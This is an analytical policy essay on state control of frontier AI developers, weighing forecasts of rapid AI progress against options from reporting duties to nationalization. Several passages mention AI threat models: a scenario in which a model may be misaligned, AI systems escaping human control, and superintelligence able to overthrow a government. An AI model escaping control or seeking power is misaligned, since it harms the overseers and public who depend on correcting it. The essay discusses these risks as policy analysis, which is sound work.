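# State Control of Frontier AI Developers as a Response to Forecasts of Rapid Progress

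## What it means for a state to control an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, none of which is state-owned. State control of a frontier developer means that a government can make the company's main decisions, whether or not it owns the company. Some forecasters expect AI that can do the work of the best AI researchers within a year or two, which has led officials and policy writers to ask whether private firms should keep making those decisions alone. People often call state control nationalization, but outright state ownership is only one form of it and probably not the most likely.

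California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Skadden's guide, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The statute's text, as reproduced by CounselStack, also covers a company that has only begun training if it intends to use that much computing power, so a company can count as a frontier developer before anyone knows what its finished model can do. The law places its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

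### What a developer decides

Seven kinds of decision matter most for the question of control.

- Research direction: which abilities to pursue and which to leave alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's stock-market filing line by line and concluded, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the core of its business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build better AI systems.
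- Training runs: when to train a new model, how large to make it, and when to stop.
- Custody of model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds a copy can run it. Custody covers where the copies sit, who can reach them, and whether the company publishes them.
- Release: whether, when and to whom a model becomes available. The power to decide this is release authority. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept a model called Mythos from the general public because of its skill at cyberattacks, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software.
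- Permitted uses: what customers may do with a model. When Anthropic's Claude went onto classified US government networks in July 2025, the Pentagon accepted the company's bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, as the Hudson Institute recounts.
- Allocation of compute, the chips and data centers on which models train and run. A developer divides these between research, paying customers and everyone else who wants them. The sums are large: Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing.
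- Distribution of profit: how much goes to investors, staff, new data centers or the public.

Developers share some of these rights with their suppliers. Most developers depend on a few large cloud companies for computing power, and a cloud company that hosts a model can help or hinder its release. A government can therefore influence a developer through its suppliers without giving the developer any orders.

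A government's rights over a company's decisions can also vary in strength. It may be entitled to learn of a decision, to forbid it, or to make it. If officials can only forbid a release, the company can still shelve the model, or fix it and ask again. A power to command is much stronger, because officials can then require work that the company would rather not do. A company can hold a veto over the government's plans too. Anthropic's limits on military use amounted to one, and Anthropic refused to give it up when the Pentagon asked in early 2026 to use Claude for any lawful military purpose.

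### Why ownership and control come apart

The people who own a company and the people who control it can be different. An ordinary share carries both a claim on profits and a vote, but Anthropic has separated the two. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock. Class A, the one on sale, has a claim on profits and one vote a share. Class N has the same claim on profits but no votes, except where the law requires them, and its holders are mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google. A single Class F share, which a company of the seven co-founders will hold, has 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits. A single Class T share, which also has no economic rights, allows a body of financially disinterested trustees to elect a majority of the board. Employees receive Class E shares, which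 have a vote on a few matters and no economic rights.

A government that bought every Class A share in Anthropic would collect a large part of the profits but could never cast more than 49.9% of the general vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains this ceiling in detail. The government would prevail only when the founders could not agree among themselves, because the Class F share then follows the split of the Class A votes. It also would not choose most of the directors. A government that somehow obtained the Class F and Class T shares would make most of the decisions but receive no dividend.

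The US government has made deals of both kinds outside AI. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel announced that the stake is passive. The government has no board seat and no governance or information rights, and it agreed to vote with the board on nearly everything. Its only means of influence under the deal is a five-year warrant to buy a further 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's holding in its foundry business (the part that makes chips for other firms) drops below 51%. The warrant makes it more expensive for Intel to reduce its holding below that level, but doesn't affect its other decisions.

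U.S. Steel is the opposite case. When Nippon Steel took over the company, a national security agreement gave the U.S. government one "golden share". The law firm Cravath, drawing on media reports and the Commerce Secretary's public account, writes that the government cannot sell the share and receives no money from it, but that U.S. Steel needs the consent of the share's holder to, for example, move its headquarters. The president holds the share. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump named a Commerce Department official to exercise its powers and appointed a government lawyer to the board.

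A state can control a developer without owning even a single share. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers after the US government imposed an export control barring foreign nationals from using them, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A plan for public shareholding therefore leaves control undecided until someone specifies which votes and vetoes come with the shares. One such plan is Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to collect equity in AI companies through a stock tax (Fortune, 2026).

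### Nationalization and soft nationalization

Nationalization is the transfer of a company, or a controlling part of it, to state ownership. The Intel purchase falls well short of that. In soft nationalization, developers stay privately owned, but the government gains more control over them through contracts, orders, reporting duties and security rules.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposed the idea of soft nationalization in AI in 2024. It was responding to a widely discussed forecast that the US government would combine the country's AI research into a single state project modeled on the Manhattan Project. The group thought this forecast was oversimplified. It listed thirteen categories of policy levers, each ranging from light to heavy. For example, a government might place a liaison officer in a company's offices or take over its board, and it might ask for reports on large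 training runs or ban them. The group argued that officials would combine such levers as their security concerns grew, and would turn to total nationalization only as a last resort.

The group argued that American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, and that a takeover would remove both the competitors and their incentives. Some developers also sat inside corporations worth more than $1 trillion each, which had built their long-term plans around the models, so a government could neither easily buy the whole corporation nor easily separate out the AI division. The group's main argument, though, was that officials could probably use less drastic measures to keep models away from rivals and secure them for national defense without owning anything, in which case a takeover would bring them a great deal of trouble for little extra gain.

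Critics objected that these reasons apply to a government that sees AI as a normal industry. A government convinced that superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at almost every mental task) was close would not let share prices or lawsuits stop it. The group replied that even an alarmed government would care chiefly about some uses, such as weapons and cyber operations, and could control those while leaving the commercial business alone. It also expected that officials would take several years to become that alarmed and would try the softer levers in the meantime. The first point seems sound. The second depends on the pace of the technology, because if capabilities jump within months, officials may not have time to try the softer levers first.

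Banks and drug makers routinely report to regulators without being called nationalized, so a single reporting rule or government contract does not deserve the label "soft nationalization." The label fits better when such measures accumulate until officials, in practice, make decisions that the company used to make. Writers also use the term in different senses. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes every version, reserves "hard" nationalization for government ownership and applies "soft" to equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. That definition of "soft" includes the Intel deal, which gave the government almost no say in the company, but excludes the June directive to Anthropic, which took two models off the market.

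### Four steps from reporting to ownership

A state can have some control over an AI developer without owning it. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review, treats nationalization as a question of who has custody of frontier systems, who controls access to them, who may release them and who has the final say, with the seizure of a company as the most extreme case. It predicts that the United States will escalate in stages, through visibility, conditional permission and operational integration, and will seriously consider ownership only if those fail or a crisis intervenes.

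Visibility means that the state knows what the developer is doing. Its instruments are reports on training runs and large computing clusters, model tests, incident notices, and security requirements. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models share their safety-test results. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 is less demanding in that it is voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, another law firm's summary, quotes a clause under which nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The company therefore still decides formally, but it may have less choice in practice. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government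 now expects early access and continuous consultation around big launches, and the Cairo Review essay likens this to an informal review before release.

Under conditional permission, a developer may act only if the state agrees. Officials might hold back certain deployments, restrict who can use a model, forbid the publication of weights, or claim authority over dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. Licensing, the simplest form, forbids training or releasing a model until an authority approves it, and it doesn't require the state to own shares in the developer. China applies a version of this rule to release, requiring every public-facing AI service to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it opens. Lawfare reports that developers had completed this filing for more than 700 generative models by the end of 2025.

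Operational integration brings the state into the developer's daily work. The company builds models in classified programs, comes to rely on defense and intelligence contracts, keeps selected models in secure facilities, and directs some of its capacity as the government asks. The government may give it priority access to chips and electric power, and each side comes to depend on the other. The Pentagon, for example, accepted Anthropic's limits on Claude in 2025 but tried to remove them the following year, after the model had gone into use on classified networks. The Cairo Review essay predicts that a state whose cyber operations or targeting rely on frontier models will demand assured access and a right to override the developer. It compares the result to the defense industry, with its private owners, security clearances and government priority in a crisis, and judges that this arrangement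 suits the American system better than outright state ownership.

A state with controlling ownership of an AI developer can make the decisions that laws and contracts don't cover because their drafters didn't foresee them. This matters in AI, where next year's important decision may be one that nobody has yet thought to regulate. The state would also share in the developer's profits and losses, and a takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that no court could resolve quickly.

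Governments do not have to take these steps in order. Claude was in use on classified networks in July 2025, although the United States had no licensing rule for AI models, and the order of June 2026 did not create one. A stake like the one in Intel makes the government a part-owner without information rights, so its shares do not give it even visibility into the company. The last row of the table therefore refers only to ownership that carries control.

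| Step | What the state can do | Decision rights that move to the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility | Require or receive reports, test models, set security standards | None outright, though security standards limit how the developer keeps its weights |
| Conditional permission | Forbid, delay or attach conditions | A veto over release, over publication of weights and over high-risk uses; also over training runs, if licensing covers them |
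| Operational integration | Direct the work that the developer does for the state | Permitted uses in government work, a share of compute, part of research direction, custody of selected models |
| Controlling ownership | Decide whatever law and contract leave open | All seven, including the distribution of profit |

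## How forecasts of rapid progress become a case for state control

Governments usually regulate an industry after its products have caused trouble. The case for taking control of AI developers early depends instead on capability forecasts, which are predictions of what AI systems will be able to do and when. The most important of these concern automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and so might speed up AI progress. If that happens within a year or two, a government that waits for visible harm may have no time left to respond. But forecasters who follow the field closely disagree by more than a decade about when AI will match human experts across fields.

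### The time-horizon trend

Much of the argument about pace starts from one series of measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. It then gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve that can be written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

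In March 2025 METR put the horizon of a leading model at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The doubling time then fell, from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August, according to AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time was down to about 3.6 months.

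The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the newest figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test for a more worrying bias. If METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

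Some of the gains in the trend may also have been easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, which gives some support to extrapolating from current performance.

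Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with the series. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to Cotra's original forecast, but METR used different tasks, so the match is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

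A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for 27 hours or do an employee's job for three days. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who take longer than someone familiar with the project would. Its tasks are also cleaner than most work because they come with full instructions and a computer can usually score the result.

Results are much weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI also tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models tended to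 reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated the gap between benchmarks and real work from figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If it stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmarks by about a year and a half at the current pace, which would delay the fast trend but not slow it. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would be a more serious problem for the forecasts.

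### When AI might do the research

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, produced the forecast that did most to shorten the debate's time scale. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They define this roughly as when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

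These dates were a sharp change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR's investigation of Anthropic did the most to change their minds. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the study and estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points on an internal capability index 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of rating the difficulty of the tests gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

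METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. The AI Futures Project used this to calculate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, which added to 1 gives about 1.7. With the lowest of METR's alternative estimates, the same calculation gives only 1.08, so the conclusion depends heavily on which estimate is right and on a percentage that METR calls a guess. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

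The table gives the main methods the group used to produce its dates. "Research taste" is skill at choosing which experiments to run, and "uplift" is the speedup people get from using AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
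| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software uplift per point of a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several use the same METR report or figures from Anthropic, so an error there would shift their results together. The full model had also done badly just before, when even its most aggressive version put the chance of a speedup of 1.7 by November below 4%. Discarding the runs that missed makes the model fit today's estimate but doesn't explain why most runs missed.

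Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, interprets the same developments more cautiously. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, considerably sooner than in 2025, when Erdil and a colleague said on Patel's podcast that they expected it to take three decades.

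A large panel expected even slower progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. It asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

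The panel answered before most of the evidence from the second half of 2026 was available. Its experts expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. The median expert also expected an 8-hour horizon at that reliability by 2030, whereas at even the old seven-month doubling time, the horizon would reach that length early in 2027. The panel could still be right about jobs, because benchmark results and effects on employment can diverge for the reasons Naam gives, but the distant dates it forecast deserve less weight than they did in May.

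### From a forecast to a takeover

None of these forecasts mentions ownership. An advocate of early state control has to get there through a chain of further claims:

1. AI systems take over most AI research.
2. Progress then speeds up a great deal.
3. The leading developer gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, or loses control of its own systems.
4. Ordinary lawmaking is too slow to respond.
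5. The state must therefore take charge beforehand.

The claim about automation is strongest for coding and experiments with a clear score. Choosing what to work on is harder to automate, and METR's and Epoch's tests found the models weak at it. A company could partly make up for this by having AI systems try a thousand mediocre ideas if checking each one takes few resources, but not if each experiment ties up a large part of a data center for weeks. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, concedes that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work, yet still expects superintelligence by 2030.

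Whether automation would lead to runaway progress depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose that each round of improvements doubles the speed of research, and that the next round needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. If the first round takes a year, the next three take nine months, about seven months and about five months, and even an infinite number of rounds would finish within four years. If each round instead needs three times as much research as the last, each takes longer than the one before, so progress slows despite the better AI. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil. Erdil doubts that better software alone, running on a fixed pool of chips, would sustain the feedback loop for long, and puts the chance of this happening over the next three years at 10–20%.

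A 1.7-fold speedup alone is not evidence of such a loop. If it stayed constant, it would compress ten years of progress into about six, which is fast but leaves a government several years to respond. The AI Futures Project is alarmed because the speedup grew over a few months. Well before the latest data, experts disagreed about what automated research would lead to. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters on this question, in a pilot study meant partly to find out where they disagreed most.

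The claim about the leader combines two different dangers. The first is that a company pulls so far ahead that it, or the country hosting it, can dominate the rest. A constant 1.7-fold speedup would extend a six-month lead to about fourteen months within a year, provided the rival got no speedup and did not steal the leader's work. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model weights. A lead is not decisive if a rival can copy the leader's work, and tighter security would do more to protect the lead than a change of owner.

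The other danger is that the leader's systems stop doing what anyone wants. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He recommended that developers pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets. The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that safety policy should revolve around this scenario, and suggests that debating whether an explosion is near may be the wrong discussion (Smith 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*).

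Arguing for state control because legislation is slow implicitly assumes that the state would handle the danger better. Officials who took over a developer would inherit its staff and its unsolved alignment problems, and they might be under more pressure than the company to stay ahead of China. A government could also prepare without taking control, by building the expertise to understand what developers report and by deciding in advance who may order a shutdown. Rapid progress makes this preparation more urgent, but justifying state control over a company's main decisions also requires comparing how officials and executives would use that power.

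A long chain of claims is also less likely to be true than it seems. If each of the five claims had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 33%. Advocates can fairly reply that a one-in-three chance of catastrophe is plenty of reason to act.

### Two predictions of state involvement

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the argument in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He extrapolated growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and concluded that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was plausible by 2027. He expected automated research to then compress many years of progress into about one. He thought the US government would become seriously alarmed around 2026 or 2027, and that some kind of government project to build advanced AI would exist by 2027 or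 2028. In his view, no startup could protect such a technology from foreign spies or be trusted to command it.

Aschenbrenner thought the government could do this without buying the companies. He suggested that the developers and cloud providers might join with the state through something like defense contracts, agreeing more or less voluntarily, while the core researchers moved to a secure site. This is a far-reaching form of what the previous section called operational integration. He predicted this arrangement and also recommended it, because he wanted the United States to keep a lead over China and use part of that lead for safety work.

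*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, month by month. The Defense Department starts contracting with the company directly in late 2026. After China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, the White House tightens its control over the company and adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. In October, after a leaked memo reveals that a newer model may be misaligned, the government sets up an oversight committee of government officials and company executives. The scenario has two endings, depending on whether the committee chooses to press on or slow down. In the slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain.

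Most of these dates are still in the future, so only the early predictions can be checked. Direct military use came sooner than in the scenario. Claude was on classified networks by July 2025, well over a year before OpenBrain gets its contract in the scenario. The June 2026 order on early access to models and the export directive to Anthropic suggest that officials in Washington also became alarmed roughly when Aschenbrenner predicted. But as of December 2026, the leading developers are still separate, competing private companies, and the government has not moved their researchers into a state project. It has moved toward control through individual orders and disputes, which looks more like the soft nationalization that Convergence Analysis predicted in reply to Aschenbrenner.

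The scenario's record on the technology is mixed. Its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised the figure to about 75% in July. At the 65% pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Yet by November the group thought that the speedup due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These findings can both be true, because the grading covered a range of past predictions, while the November estimate concerned how much AI was contributing to research at one company.

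### How long a government would have

A short calculation makes the claim about slow lawmaking easier to examine. If a horizon starts at H hours and doubles every d months, then after m months it is H × 2^(m/d). Starting from METR's 27 hours:

| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | about 270 hours | about 2,700 hours |
| 7 months (METR, early 2025) | about 89 hours | about 290 hours |

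At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of skilled work and 89 hours is a little over two. The slower trend takes almost two years to reach the level that the faster one reaches in one. A government would therefore have about a year more warning under the slower trend, and the historical record leaves room for some reasonable disagreement about which trend to use.

Some laws take much longer to enact than others. California's SB 53 took about nine months from introduction to signature in 2025, and came into effect three months later. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force in August 2024, with many of its duties starting later. Over those 40 months, a horizon doubling every seven months would grow about 50-fold, and one doubling every 3.6 months would grow more than 2,000-fold. The larger figure is only illustrative, since no test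 could measure it and no one knows whether the trend would last. But it shows why people who believe the fast trend have so little faith in a comprehensive law written from scratch.

A government can take over a company much faster than it can pass a law. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to rescue the insurer AIG, in return for a stake of nearly 80%, within days of learning how bad its position was. But AIG needed the money. A profitable AI developer with hostile founders could contest a seizure in court while its researchers left for other jobs. Even if officials gained legal authority over the company within a week, that would not make them able to run it by then.

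Orders under existing law, such as the June directive to Anthropic, are even quicker. The claim that lawmaking is too slow therefore holds for new, detailed legislation if progress follows the fast trend, but much less for existing powers. It is a good argument for creating powers before a crisis, with clear limits on when officials may use them. Senate bill S. 2938 of 2025, for instance, would have officials study options including possible nationalization. Using such powers early needs further justification.

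### Acting on an uncertain forecast

A simple decision rule can illustrate how confident a government would need to be in fast progress before taking control. The harm values in it are made up. Let p be the probability of fast progress. If the government takes control and progress turns out to be slow, the unnecessary control causes harm C, for example through lost innovation or abuse of power. If it waits and progress is fast, the lack of control causes harm L. The rule assumes that the other two outcomes cause no harm.

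| | Fast progress (probability p) | Slow progress (probability 1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take control | 0 | C |
| Wait | L | 0 |

A government that takes control does harm C if the forecast of rapid progress is wrong, and one that waits allows harm L if the forecast is right. If the forecast has probability p of being right, the expected harm is (1 − p)C from taking control and pL from waiting. Taking control has the lower expected harm when p is greater than C/(C + L). If L is four times C, this threshold is 20%.

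If "fast progress" means AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Kokotajlo's probability is well over the threshold and Erdil's is almost exactly on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a different question, but its figures imply only about a 20% chance of human-level professional AI by 2039, so its chance of anything similar before 2029 must be far lower. Even if these forecasters agreed on L and C, they would therefore give a government different advice. L and C are no easier to agree on, and the threshold changes with them. It rises to 50% if L equals C and drops to 10% if L is nine times C.

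The rule also favors state control by assuming that it prevents the whole loss. If control prevents only half of L, the threshold with the same numbers becomes 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. If it prevents a quarter, the threshold is 50%. Control could also make the loss larger if officials raced harder than the company or used its systems against their own citizens. In that case, no probability of fast progress would justify control.

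Smaller, reversible steps do well under this kind of uncertainty. Suppose a package of reporting duties, security rules and a temporary power to delay releases causes a loss of only 0.2 if it proves unnecessary, because officials can repeal it, and halves the loss from fast progress. At a 20% probability of fast progress, full control and waiting each have an expected loss of 0.8, while the package has an expected loss of 0.56. With these numbers, the package is the best choice for any probability between about 9% and 29%, and full control is best only above that range.

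Starting with a small step has a greater advantage if evidence keeps arriving, because the government can still take a larger one. Forecasts in this field move a lot. Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates back during 2025 and then brought them forward in 2026. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November revision came only three months after one that changed little. A state that bought a developer because of one update could see the next one reverse it, after the founders had left and the state had attached a new ministry to the company. Kokotajlo would object that waiting is also irreversible if superintelligence arrives first. He is right, so the package has to include a working power to stop something quickly as well as a duty to report.

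Even if a government were certain of rapid progress, it would still have to choose between taking control and imposing a halt, an enforced stop to training AI above a set level. Aschenbrenner expected automated research by about 2027 and wanted a state-backed effort to stay ahead. Lifland and colleagues expect it in the same year, but "AI 2040: Plan A" calls for an industry-wide pause leading to an international agreement. Their disagreement with Aschenbrenner is mostly about the source of the danger.

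We can account for this in the rule by splitting L. Suppose 3 of the 4 units of loss would come from a rival country taking the lead, and 1 from AI systems escaping human control. A state-run race that removed only the rivalry danger would leave a loss of 1, whereas a halt in one country that removed only the danger from its own AI would leave a loss of 3. If the 3 and the 1 were swapped, the halt would be the better policy. The probability of fast progress multiplies both remaining losses equally, so raising it from 30% to 90% makes each policy more urgent without changing which is better, as long as the two would do equal harm if unnecessary. An international halt could reduce both dangers if rivals obeyed it, but whether they would obey depends on verification and diplomacy, which time horizons don't measure.

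## The reasons offered for taking control

There are at least five arguments for state control of AI developers, and a person can accept one while rejecting the rest. They concern rivalry with China, the military's freedom of action, safety, democratic legitimacy, and the chance that the companies will run out of money. The rivalry and safety arguments depend on rapid progress. The legitimacy and financial arguments can hold without it, and the financial argument is strongest if the forecasts of rapid progress are wrong.

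### Rivalry with China

Some people argue for state control because of rivalry between nations. They believe superintelligence would settle the balance of military power, so the United States must have it before an adversary does and can't count on private firms to build it first or keep it secure. Aschenbrenner gave the fullest version of this argument in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thought a lead of a few months could decide a war, and the whole US arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.

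Much of Aschenbrenner's case rests on the risk of theft. A company can encrypt its files, but it can't vet its staff as an intelligence service does or defend a data center against a military attack. He thought security alone was almost enough to justify a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) takes a similar view of the danger and concludes that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer.

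This argument depends on very fast progress. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains that military advantage is relative, so if AI improves armies gradually, a rival can run its own program and stay roughly level. Only a sudden leap, big enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent, would leave the slower country at the mercy of the faster one. A Lawfare essay similarly objects that the word "race" implies a finish line, when American superiority in AI may bring only marginal benefits.

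Katzke and Futerman then argue that the assumption of a sudden leap also gives states reasons not to race. A system able to overpower a nuclear state could also overpower the state that built it if the builders lost control, and control is hardest to keep when capabilities jump. A rival that understood the stakes might attack before the project was complete, and whoever ran a successful project would hold enormous power at home. They conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that neither raced and races only because it fears the other will.

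An example with invented payoffs shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a country gets 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 4q for holding back and 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2, for racing. Holding back is better when q is above two-thirds, so inspections that make each side more confident that the other will hold back can change what both do. If racing alone gave a payoff of 5, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better at any value of q.

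Aschenbrenner would reply that only a country with a clear lead can enforce limits on everyone else. Verification may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expected. They assumed that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI, but in 2026 the companies closest to automating research sell general-purpose models to ordinary businesses. On the other hand, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash program could provoke the race its planners feared.

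The economist Tyler Cowen accepts that there is an arms race and thinks nationalization would lose it. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), a summary of his essay, Cowen points out that private firms built the strongest models even in China, that top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and that governments have a poor record of scaling up advanced software. These points count heavily against moving researchers into the civil service, but much less against the contract-based venture Aschenbrenner had in mind, which could keep the staff and their pay.

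### A company's veto over the military

One argument for state control is that in a democracy, elected officials decide within the law how the armed forces fight, so a supplier that forbids a lawful use is making military policy without having been elected. The Pentagon took this position in its dispute with Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* quotes the Pentagon's statement on operational decisions: "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms". Aschenbrenner had earlier made the same point about superintelligence in stronger terms, arguing that the United States doesn't keep its government's nuclear weapons in check by letting companies have arsenals of their own.

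The argument from sovereignty holds without a forecast, but only if the military depends on one supplier. The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in July 2025. While several companies offer similar models, officials can buy from another if one refuses a use. If rapid progress put one developer far ahead, its refusal would become a veto. The Cairo Review essay predicts that the state's attitude will harden at that point.

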